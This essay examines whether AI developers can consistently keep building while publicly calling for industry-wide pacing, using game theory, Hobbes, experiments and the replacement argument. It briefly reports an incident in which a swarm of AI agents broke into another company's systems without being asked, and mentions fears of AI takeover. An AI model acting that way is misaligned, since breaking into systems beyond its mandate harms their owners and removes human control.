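# The ethics of building what you publicly argue should be stopped

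## The position and the questions it raises

Some people and companies build a technology while arguing in public that everyone who builds it, themselves included, should stop or slow down. Physicists took this position on nuclear weapons they had helped design, and some manufacturers have taken it on their own products. The position spread in artificial intelligence after 2023, and by late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed some version of it. Critics call these builders hypocrites or suspect that their warnings are a form of advertising. Defenders reply that a builder can sincerely want a rule for everyone without having a duty to follow it alone.

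A person or company builds X and says publicly that X, or the speed at which builders are improving it, endangers other people. It asks all builders, including itself, to stop or slow down, but keeps building in the meantime. The request differs from a plain attempt to hold back competitors because it also applies to the person or company making it. The case also differs from that of someone who resigns and then protests, since the building continues.

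Such an agent asks for coordinated restraint, in which all relevant builders stop or slow down together. At least for now, it declines unilateral restraint, in which one builder stops or slows down regardless of what the others do. Coordinated restraint can take the form of a halt, which stops development for a fixed time or until some condition holds, or pacing, which slows improvement in AI capabilities without stopping development. Public debate often confuses the two. The difference matters for the charge of hypocrisy, since a builder who asks only for pacing has never said that building should stop.

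### Who holds it in AI

The AI versions of this position involve frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their critics and many of their own staff worry that people will lose control of such systems or use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

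In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Most leaders of AI companies did not sign, but Elon Musk did, and the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names him as the exception. That July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

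The other company heads were by then warning of disaster without asking anyone to stop. Time reported in 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for limits. That year, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime. But they were already open to a form of pacing, and suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap how fast frontier capability grew each year.

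Amodei moved in stages towards asking for a slower pace. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for a government power to block their release, modelled on aviation safety regulation. These measures would regulate products but not the pace of research. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment.

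On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, Mowshowitz (2026) counted 1,224 signers, including Amodei, and noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Beyond that request, the signers disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping".

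Two essays in September went further. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

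Six days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called outright for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Two developments had persuaded him: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
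- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. He wrote that under pacing, model training and technical progress continue, but companies get adequate time to make their models safe. He also thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with the September call within hours.

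In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. As Parekh summarises them, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a model or use it internally. Government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both release and training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would have to pass before a much stronger model could help improve the next one. Capability thresholds would stop any model whose safety had not kept up. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. On the last point he added, "if we ever came to believe differently,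 we would stop".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They asked for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for a rule requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they had not said where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, read it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, since Altman and Brockman did offer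 a criterion for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models do. But they attached no number or enforcer to it, so it does not bind anyone yet.

Others want a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for doing so. The pacing proposals of Amodei and of Altman and Brockman could also stop a particular model for as long as its safeguards fall short. But they let development continue unless a model fails a test, whereas the prohibition would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until its advocates had won that consensus and support.

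### Why the gap between words and conduct varies

Strictly speaking, hardly any leading builder argues that AI development should stop. Musk came closest, in 2023. One way to measure the gap between what builders say and do is to ask how much would change at their own company if everyone adopted their proposal tomorrow.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that governments might use later. They can keep working while someone develops those tools, so their jobs barely conflict with their request. The conflict is greater for signers whose own comments went beyond the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow down.

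In 2023 Musk asked the AI industry to stop racing, then entered the race himself within four months. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a newcomer could have respected its terms while catching up, but the gap between his public position and his actions was still wide. In 2026 employees of his AI company were the only group conspicuously missing from the July signatures, by Mowshowitz's count.

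Anthropic's conduct can be roughly compared with what Amodei, its head, recommends. He wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days as one of several voluntary steps. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes the difference. So the company is doing only part of what he thinks everyone should do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was then winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The same comparison can't be made for Altman and Brockman until they say where the first limit lies.

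Pachocki is the plainest example. He directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because, he wrote, "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". In the next paragraph he denied that greatly accelerating the field is the right thing for researchers to do collectively, even though his own work is helping to accelerate it.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about people like Pachocki tend to mix three questions. Are the builder's beliefs, wishes and actions consistent with one another? Is the builder's work morally permissible? And should anyone believe the builder's warning?

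Suppose that several tanneries discharge waste into a river. One owner says the waste is poisoning the town downstream and campaigns for a ban that would bind every tannery. She keeps discharging in the meantime, because stopping alone would bankrupt her and leave the river nearly as dirty. Her wishes are consistent, since she would most like every tannery to stop but would rather they all continue than go bankrupt herself. But she may still be wrong to continue. If her own share of the waste is enough to make some people ill, her support for a ban does not answer their complaint against her.

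In a different version of the case, the waste is harmless, the owner knows it, and she wants a ban because only a large firm like hers could afford the alternative process. Discharging the waste is then permissible, and her warning is false. A doctor who smokes and tells patients that smoking kills may be weak-willed or inconsistent, but the patients would be foolish to ignore the advice for that reason.

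As the doctor's case shows, believing a warning involves judging whether the speaker is sincere and whether the claim is true. These questions are easiest to separate when outsiders can check the claim themselves. The townspeople can test the water, and anyone can study the attack on Hugging Face without forming a view of Amodei's character. Outsiders have less evidence for judging his fear that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, because much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. The speaker's sincerity matters more when a warning relies more on private knowledge.

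The questions are separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to another. The truer the warning, the harder it is to justify building the technology, because something that might kill everybody needs a much stronger defence than something with a small chance of causing harm. Amodei argues that the danger is not fixed and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He hopes competition will push others to be as careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a fair description of what the strategy depends on, but it gives no reason to think the belief is false. Whether care can reduce the risk that far is the main factual dispute behind the moral one.

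### Ideas for judging the builder

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether it is permissible to build what one publicly argues should be stopped, because they judge actions in different ways. Three ideas are central to this debate.

According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best overall results among those available. Judging a builder this way means comparing the world in which it builds with the world in which it does not, including how everyone else would react. Anthropic has defended itself in these terms. In a passage that Lawfare quoted, the company called its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. But by the same comparison, building may be wrong if a company's entry makes its rivals go faster.

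Other moral theories limit what one may do to people even for the sake of better results. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The relevant limit for AI is on exposing people to grave danger without their agreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, appealed to something like it in his comments on the July statement. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Some philosophers treat such limits as absolute. Others hold that crossing one is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it but stronger reasons may outweigh that reason. On that view, a builder could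 be justified and still owe something to the people it puts at risk.

The last idea, integrity, concerns how a person's actions relate to their deepest commitments. Someone who believes that a project may end in catastrophe has a reason not to help build it, even if someone else would immediately take their place. Comparing outcomes can miss this reason, because it treats the person and the replacement as interchangeable. It is less clear that a company can have integrity in the same sense, since its commitments may change with its staff and owners. For individuals, the strain is easy to recognise. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, wrote that he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

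## How building and calling for a joint halt can be consistent

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It opens with a Newsweek report on why professional hockey players still didn't wear helmets after a blow from a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the others didn't. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them".

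The player is making two different comparisons. When he dresses for a game, the other players will be bareheaded whatever he does. Wearing a helmet would make him safer, but many players believed it would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. When he considers a league rule, he compares a game in which everyone wears a helmet with one in which nobody does. The rule would make everyone safer without putting anyone at a disadvantage. He can prefer to go without a helmet in the first case and prefer that everyone wear one in the second without contradicting himself.

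A rule can also change what a choice means to other people. Schelling pointed out that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Good intentions were less effective than a rule. After Green's injury, his teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling remarked that television viewers in Boston knew he had not.

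Schelling's paper reports only what one player said about himself and most of his colleagues. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) goes further, saying that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret ballots, but the paper mentions no ballots. The argument doesn't depend on how many players shared the player's attitude, since it shows only that such an attitude can make sense. His attitude is conditional cooperation, which means being willing to hold back only if enough others do.

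### Two games that look alike from outside

Suppose two builders, A and B, must each either build or hold back. The table below ranks the four possible outcomes for each builder from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first in each cell.

A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does best by building whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint building:

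| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

An assurance game is a situation in which each party prefers to hold back if sure that the other will, and to build if not:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In both tables, the builders prefer joint restraint to joint building, and the best reply to a rival who builds is to build. So in either situation a builder can sincerely ask for joint restraint while continuing to build. The tables differ in what A wants if B holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would rather build, so a promise from B is not enough, and A needs an arrangement that also restrains A. In the assurance game, A would rather hold back too, and needs only good reason to believe that B will. Schelling drew much the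 same distinction, writing that some better outcomes are self-enforcing once people confidently expect them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make everyone's choice conditional on everyone else's.

How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on how bad it would be for A to be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that B holds back, and let the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth to A as well as how A ranks it. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If A thinks it would be a disaster to hold back while B builds, and scores that outcome at −5 instead of 1, *p* must be above seven eighths. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is worth one point more than holding back at every value of *p*, so assurance about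 B cannot make holding back the better choice for A.

Outsiders can't tell which table describes AI companies by watching them build, because both predict building. A better clue is whether a company's leader thinks the company can build the technology safely. A leader who thinks nobody can yet control it has little reason to want to be the only one building it, and the situation resembles an assurance game. A leader who thinks his own systems would be safe and his rivals' would not would most like to build alone, and if his rivals think the same about themselves, they are all in a prisoner's dilemma. Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed suggests an assurance game. Amodei's confidence that careful developers can make the risks very small suggests a prisoner's dilemma. These are inferences from what they have written, and neither has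 published a ranking of the four outcomes.

"Holding back" can mean halting or only slowing down, and a builder may rank the two differently. Amodei calls a halt undesirable, so by his own account he prefers joint building to a joint halt. Neither table fits him if holding back means halting, though either might if it means slowing down. The helmet argument can therefore defend his call for a slower pace, but it would not defend him if he called for a halt, because he would be asking for something he does not want.

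Assurance also depends on what the parties can see. Schelling observed that a person may prefer to carry a weapon only if everybody else does, and he asked whether the same was true of countries and nuclear weapons. If the weapons are hidden, nobody knows whether everybody else has them. He thought reliable checks could help even where nobody could prohibit the weapons. Inspections could similarly help AI companies. They might be nearly all the companies need in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would only help the companies identify whom to punish.

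### Hobbes on conditional duty

Thomas Hobbes stated this attitude as a moral rule in *Leviathan* (1651), where he asked what people owe one another when no government protects them. In chapter 14 he wrote that everyone ought to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and may use the means of war when there is none. He added that people should be willing to give up their right to do whatever they like, if others are too.

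According to Chapter 15, such laws always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so everyone must want them to take effect, but they bind in action (*in foro externo*) only where a person has enough security that others will observe them. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would become prey to others and bring about his own ruin.

A builder that calls for joint restraint makes nearly the same defence as Hobbes, but he attached conditions to it. He held that anyone who is sufficiently sure that others will observe the laws, and still does not observe them himself, is seeking war. Once one party to an agreement has done its part, the other must do its own. A fear can cancel an agreement only if it arises from something that happened after the agreement was made, because whatever did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse him from keeping the promise. By this rule,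 a company that signed a pacing agreement with rivals it already distrusted could not later leave because of that distrust.

Hobbes's excuse may also be too narrow for builders, because he had in mind people who would lose their lives or liberty by going first. A company that would lose customers, or its place at the frontier, does not face ruin in that sense. It would need a further argument, for instance that its rivals would do great harm if it fell behind.

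### How many people cooperate conditionally

The payoff tables show that conditional cooperation is a possible attitude. To see whether people actually have it, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran an experiment with 44 students in Zurich, none of them studying economics. The students played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens to keep or to put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, including the person who gave it. A student who contributed *g* tokens therefore earned

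20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the group's total contribution).

A student who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens on balance, but the group receives 1.6. If all four students contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. In money terms, this is a prisoner's dilemma with four players.

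Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One member of each group, chosen by a die roll, then contributed according to their table, so any entry could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the 44 students gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30%, gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another six raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, and then lowered them. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. For a conditional cooperator, a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in money becomes something like an assurance game once the player's own preferences are counted.

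Later work has mostly upheld the pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications containing more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperators were again the most common type and free riders were frequent, but hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. If that last result carries over to companies, few builders will follow a plan that relies on them to hold back regardless of what others do.

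The students' reasoning is less certain. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when they played with computers, and that more than half admitted they wanted to make as much money as possible. Another team, Wang and colleagues, made participants pass a quiz before playing and concluded that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the participants in one of Wang's two studies had still wrongly answered a question about whether the contribution that earns most depends on what others give. Participants also gave more when computers gave more, even though computers don't benefit from fair treatment. Some apparent conditional cooperators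 in the laboratory are therefore probably making a mistake. The heads of AI companies know their incentives well and are unlikely to make the same one.

The tables the Zurich students filled in also point to a risk for any agreement that works by matching. Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this habit, together with the free riders, explains why contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. A single free rider would make contributions fall even if everyone else matched exactly. Suppose three people start by giving 12 tokens each, a fourth always gives nothing, and each of the three then matches the average the other members gave in the round before. That average is 8, so they give 8 in the next round and a little over 5 in the one after. If they keep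 playing, contributions fall almost to zero, even though most of the group is willing to cooperate.

### Promises that bind only when enough others join

A conditional promise can avoid this decline by fixing in advance what each party must do and how many must join before anyone has to do it. Treaties commonly work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Countries could ratify without fear that the treaty would bind them while most of the large emitters stayed out. The United States refused to join, but Russia's ratification in 2004 met the emissions threshold.

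Suppose two builders in a prisoner's dilemma can sign an agreement to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. If B refuses, A's signature has no effect and A goes on building. If B signs, A's signature replaces joint building with joint restraint, which A prefers. So A never loses by signing, and the same is true of B. Once the agreement is in force, though, each would gain by cheating, so they still need inspections and penalties. They would need much less enforcement in an assurance game, where neither wants to build while the other holds back.

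When there are many builders, someone has to decide how many must join before a halt takes effect. Schelling used *k* for the smallest group whose members would be better off holding back together even if nobody else joined. A treaty that takes effect with fewer than *k* members leaves them worse off than not signing. But a treaty that requires everybody to join gives each party a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023.

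Newcomers can also raise the number of participants an agreement needs. In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and shipowners consider an agreement to operate only a third of the time. If 90 of 100 owners join, 30 of their ships are in use at any moment along with the 10 that stayed out, which just keeps the total within the limit. If there are 120 owners, all of them must join. AI may work similarly if what matters is how many companies are developing it at full speed. An agreement among three or four leading developers might be enough today but fail after two more have caught up.

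### California's Proposition 50

California's Proposition 50 is a recent example of politicians writing a conditional position into law. In most states the legislature draws the districts that elect members of the US House of Representatives, and the party in power can gerrymander them, or draw the lines to win itself more seats. California had given the task to an independent commission, which could not take parties or sitting politicians into account. In August 2025 Texas Republicans, at President Trump's urging, advanced a new map meant to win them five more seats. California's Democrats answered with a map designed to win five for their own party, as Nguyễn and Vertuno (2025) reported in *CA Gov. Newsom signs legislation calling special election on redrawn congressional map*. Voters approved Proposition 50 that November, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's report *Rebuking Trump,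 California passed Prop 50 to redistrict in favor of Democrats* (2025).

The same measure makes it state policy to support independent commissions nationwide and asks Congress to require them. Governor Gavin Newsom and his allies made the case for it in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2025), arguing in part that California "can't unilaterally disarm". Opponents answered in the same guide that Californians could not save democracy by destroying it at home. The supporters' position was consistent because they ranked commissions everywhere first, gerrymanders everywhere second, and gerrymanders only in Republican states third.

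Under an earlier draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 8* (2025), which became Proposition 50, the new map would take effect only if Texas, Florida or another state adopted a new map without a federal court order. Legislators removed this condition on August 21. The governor's office told KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, that Texas had already moved and that the shorter text would be simpler for voters. Governor Newsom wrote, "The trigger has been triggered." The Texas House had approved its map by then, but the Texas Senate had not. The political news site IVN objected that the change had turned a conditional response into a pre-emptive one.

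The critics were right about the timing, but the clause would probably have made no practical difference because the Texas legislature passed its map that month. A more serious gap is that neither draft provided for reversal. If Texas had repealed its map the following spring, California would have kept its own. Someone who gerrymanders only because others do should want a clause that ends the gerrymander when the others stop.

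The measure has an end date instead. The commission resumes its work in 2031, after the next census, and changing that date would take another vote of the people because it is in the state constitution. The end date is a firmer commitment than the call for commissions nationwide, which, as the state's legislative analyst noted in the voter guide, does not require Congress or the legislature to act. Opponents doubted the end date too. Walters (2026) shares their doubt in *California's congressional gerrymander worked. What happens after the next census?*, expecting Democrats to want to keep as many seats as they can after the census, probably by gerrymandering. Nobody can know before 2031 whether the commission will resume its work as planned.

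The November 2026 elections raised a different doubt. California's map gave Democrats gains that Republican-led states failed to match, according to Gotta (2026), in *How Proposition 50 succeeded while Republican gerrymandering failed*. But Democrats did so well nationally that CalMatters' *Democrats' blue wave beat Texas' GOP gerrymanders* (2026) asked whether California had needed the new map at all. Voters in 2025 could not have known how well Democrats would do. Still, people who retaliate based on a forecast make the sacrifice even when the forecast is wrong, and Californians gave up their commission's map for three elections.

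The comparison with AI fails in one respect. Five extra Democratic seats in California offset five extra Republican seats in Texas, so the second wrong partly undoes the first, at least in the House. But if the danger of AI is that people lose control of it, a second company building it does not reduce that danger and may add to it.

### When the condition is a real one

Like the tannery owner, a builder can be consistent and sincere in wanting a rule for everyone, and still be wrong to carry on without it. The helmet case also makes building look more defensible than it is. A player without a helmet mostly endangers himself, and his opponents have chosen to play, whereas most of the people who might die in an AI disaster have made no such choice.

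A conditional promise also costs a company little when nobody expects the condition to be met. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion by stopping, and promises to stop if every rival does. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the promise costs the company $10 million on average, or nothing if it never intended to keep its word. The condition a company chooses therefore helps show how serious its promise is. Amodei's plan begins with an agreement among companies in democratic countries, which is easier to bring about than one that also needs China. His statement that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI is possible is much harder to use, because no rival or regulator can observe what Anthropic believes.

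Two builders who would each sincerely stop if the other did can still both keep building. In the assurance game, joint building is stable because neither builder gains by being the only one to hold back. Schelling described people stuck in this way, "everyone waiting for the others to switch". The wording of their promises can make this worse. If each builder promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word without ever stopping. They can stop together if each instead promises to stop on a given date, provided that the other commits to the same date.

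Some philosophers think that people in this position must do more than stand ready. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), edited by Campbell and Torpman, Vuko Andrić describes several accounts of how a group's duty could rest on duties of its members. On one account, which he credits to Aas, members must be prepared to do their part if they are sufficiently certain that others would too. Two builders who distrust each other could meet that requirement while racing. On another, from Collins, members must take steps towards turning the group into one that can act together. Collins's account suits builders better, because the heads of a few large companies can do a good deal to create the certainty they say they lack.

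A builder that sincerely offers to stop if others do can therefore be expected to work on bringing that about. It would support laws that bind itself, fund ways to verify compliance and let outsiders inspect it before its rivals agree to the same. It would say in advance who has to join, what they have to do and who decides whether they have done it. California's legislators reserved for themselves the decision on whether their condition had been met, and deleted the condition when it became inconvenient. A sincere builder would also avoid contracts it could fulfil only by training ever larger models, because they would make its promise harder to keep. Actions that an insincere builder would not take are better evidence than statements, and halting first for a limited time would be better still.

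The most direct test is to see how much a party holds back at each level of restraint by the others, as Fischbacher and colleagues did with their students. A builder that means what it says should slow down somewhat when its rivals do. So far outsiders have seen little more than what each company does when everyone else is racing, and in that case a free rider and a perfect conditional cooperator would both hold back nothing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors is a small amount of restraint that other companies could match.

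## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A builder that is waiting for its rivals to stop still has to explain why it may build in the meantime. The usual explanation is the replacement argument, the claim that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the same thing. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. If I don't build this technology, someone else will.
2. Theirs will do at least as much harm as mine, and just as soon.
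3. So my refusing would prevent no harm.
4. Building is wrong only if refusing would prevent some harm.
5. So it is not wrong for me to build.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show that nobody would fully take the builder's place, that the replacement would do less harm or do it later, or that building can be wrong even when refusing would prevent nothing.

William Pitt, Britain's prime minister, faced this argument in the debates over abolishing the slave trade. Opponents said that other nations would carry more slaves if Britain stopped. Pitt replied that they couldn't, because the French were busy with a rebellion in Saint-Domingue and other countries lacked the capital. He also asked how such a great evil could ever end if every nation waited for the others to agree. That question would still have needed an answer if France had recovered its colony and made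 his first reply out of date.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover observed that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody can always be found for those jobs too. Hardly anyone accepts the argument in those cases, but Glover thought that people who judge actions by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

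### How complete replacement is

When someone turns down a job, another person usually fills it. But that person may have left a similar job, which now needs filling, and the field as a whole has lost a possible worker.

Suppose AI companies employ 100 engineers of some specialised kind. For every $1,000 that pay falls, the companies want one more engineer, and one engineer leaves for other work. If two more people enter the field, 102 people want 100 jobs. Pay falls by $1,000, at which point the companies want 101 engineers and one engineer has left, so 101 are employed. The two entrants have added one engineer to the total and displaced another.

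More generally, if a given fall in pay leads companies to hire *d* more workers and *s* workers to leave, each entrant raises the total by *d*/(*d* + *s*). In the example, *d* and *s* are equal, so the fraction is one half. Replacement is complete only if *d* is zero, meaning companies would hire the same number whatever the pay. Replacement is slight if *s* is small compared with *d*, as it may be for specialists whose skills are worth much less elsewhere.

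The same reasoning applies to sellers, with the price of the product in place of pay. In some markets, other sellers completely replace one who refuses to sell. *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) gives the example of a rich warlord who buys weapons for child soldiers. The number he buys depends on his strategy and on how many children he can recruit, and hardly at all on the price. If one dealer refuses to sell to him, another sells him the same weapons. Demand for AI is much less fixed, because people use more of it as it gets cheaper and better. Another company selling AI models therefore probably takes some customers from its rivals and also enlarges the market.

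In 2014 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that some altruistic people should take high-paying but morally controversial jobs and give much of their pay to charity. If they refused, he reasoned, someone else would do the same work and probably give less. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation he co-founded, later said it had put too much weight on replaceability. An extra worker usually adds something to a field, so someone in a harmful job can't assume they add nothing to the harm.

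Replacement also takes time, which matters to anyone who wants pacing. Amodei's proposed waiting period makes sense only if a delay of two or three months can be worth having. If Anthropic's absence would have delayed the field by that long, he cannot dismiss the delay as making no difference. A company in the lead, as Karpf thought Anthropic was in 2026, is also harder to replace than one in fifth place. The calculation so far leaves out the acceleration effect, in which one builder's entry or success speeds up the others.

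### What else a refusal does

Glover thought the weapons scientist would usually have good reasons to refuse the job even if he was certain to be replaced. If he turns it down, he can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal can also affect colleagues who respect him. A scientist who refuses on principle does a little to make weapons research less respectable, whereas an ordinary applicant who loses the job complains about the shortage of posts in science.

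The scientist might take the job and still campaign against such research. Glover expected that campaign to be less effective, because people who didn't follow the scientist's subtle reasoning would think him a hypocrite. The scientist might also plan to work as slowly as he could without being dismissed. But bad faith in one part of life is hard to keep out of the rest, and a person who comes to despise himself may stop trying to act well at all.

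These effects depend on the person. Glover granted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job. A well-known scientist, such as Bertrand Russell, could do a great deal of good by refusing. By this reasoning, the replacement argument is stronger for a junior engineer at an AI company than for its chief executive, whose refusal would be news around the world.

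Some effects also build on themselves. Glover called these spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells lowers confidence and leads others to sell. If one company's restraint made it easier for the next to hold back, the total effect could be many times that of leaving one capability unbuilt. As Glover admitted, nobody can predict where such a spiral would start or how fast it would grow, so the possibility gives a builder a reason to hold back, but the builder cannot tell how strong that reason is.

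Glover was not persuaded by a simpler, familiar answer to the replacement argument, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every scientist refused to work on chemical weapons, there would be none. But a scientist can describe his act more exactly, as taking a weapons job that an equally able person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the result would be the same as when he does it alone. Requiring him to leave other people's actions out of the description would block this reply, but it can lead to terrible advice, such as telling one country to disarm when its enemies will not.

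### Harm that many builders cause together

Glover's best-known example concerns a different excuse, that one's own part is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. The bandits then start to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each of them takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers again lose their entire lunch, but each bandit can say that he has noticeably harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean.

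Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each contribution counts as a fraction of the whole, even if nobody would notice it on its own. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred lunches. Together they take all the food, so each is responsible for the equivalent of one lunch. This answers a company that says it causes only a small part of a large danger, but not one that says it would be replaced. If another bandit would replace anyone who stayed at home, staying at home would save no food.

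Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejected the idea of dividing a joint result into shares for each person involved. He imagined a hundred miners trapped underground. Five people are available to help, and any four of them can raise the miners' lift by standing on a platform. The fifth could instead save ten other people. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is twenty lives, so joining looks better than saving ten. But the ten then die, even though four people were enough to save the miners. Parfit therefore held that we should judge how much an act benefits or harms people by asking what would have happened without it.

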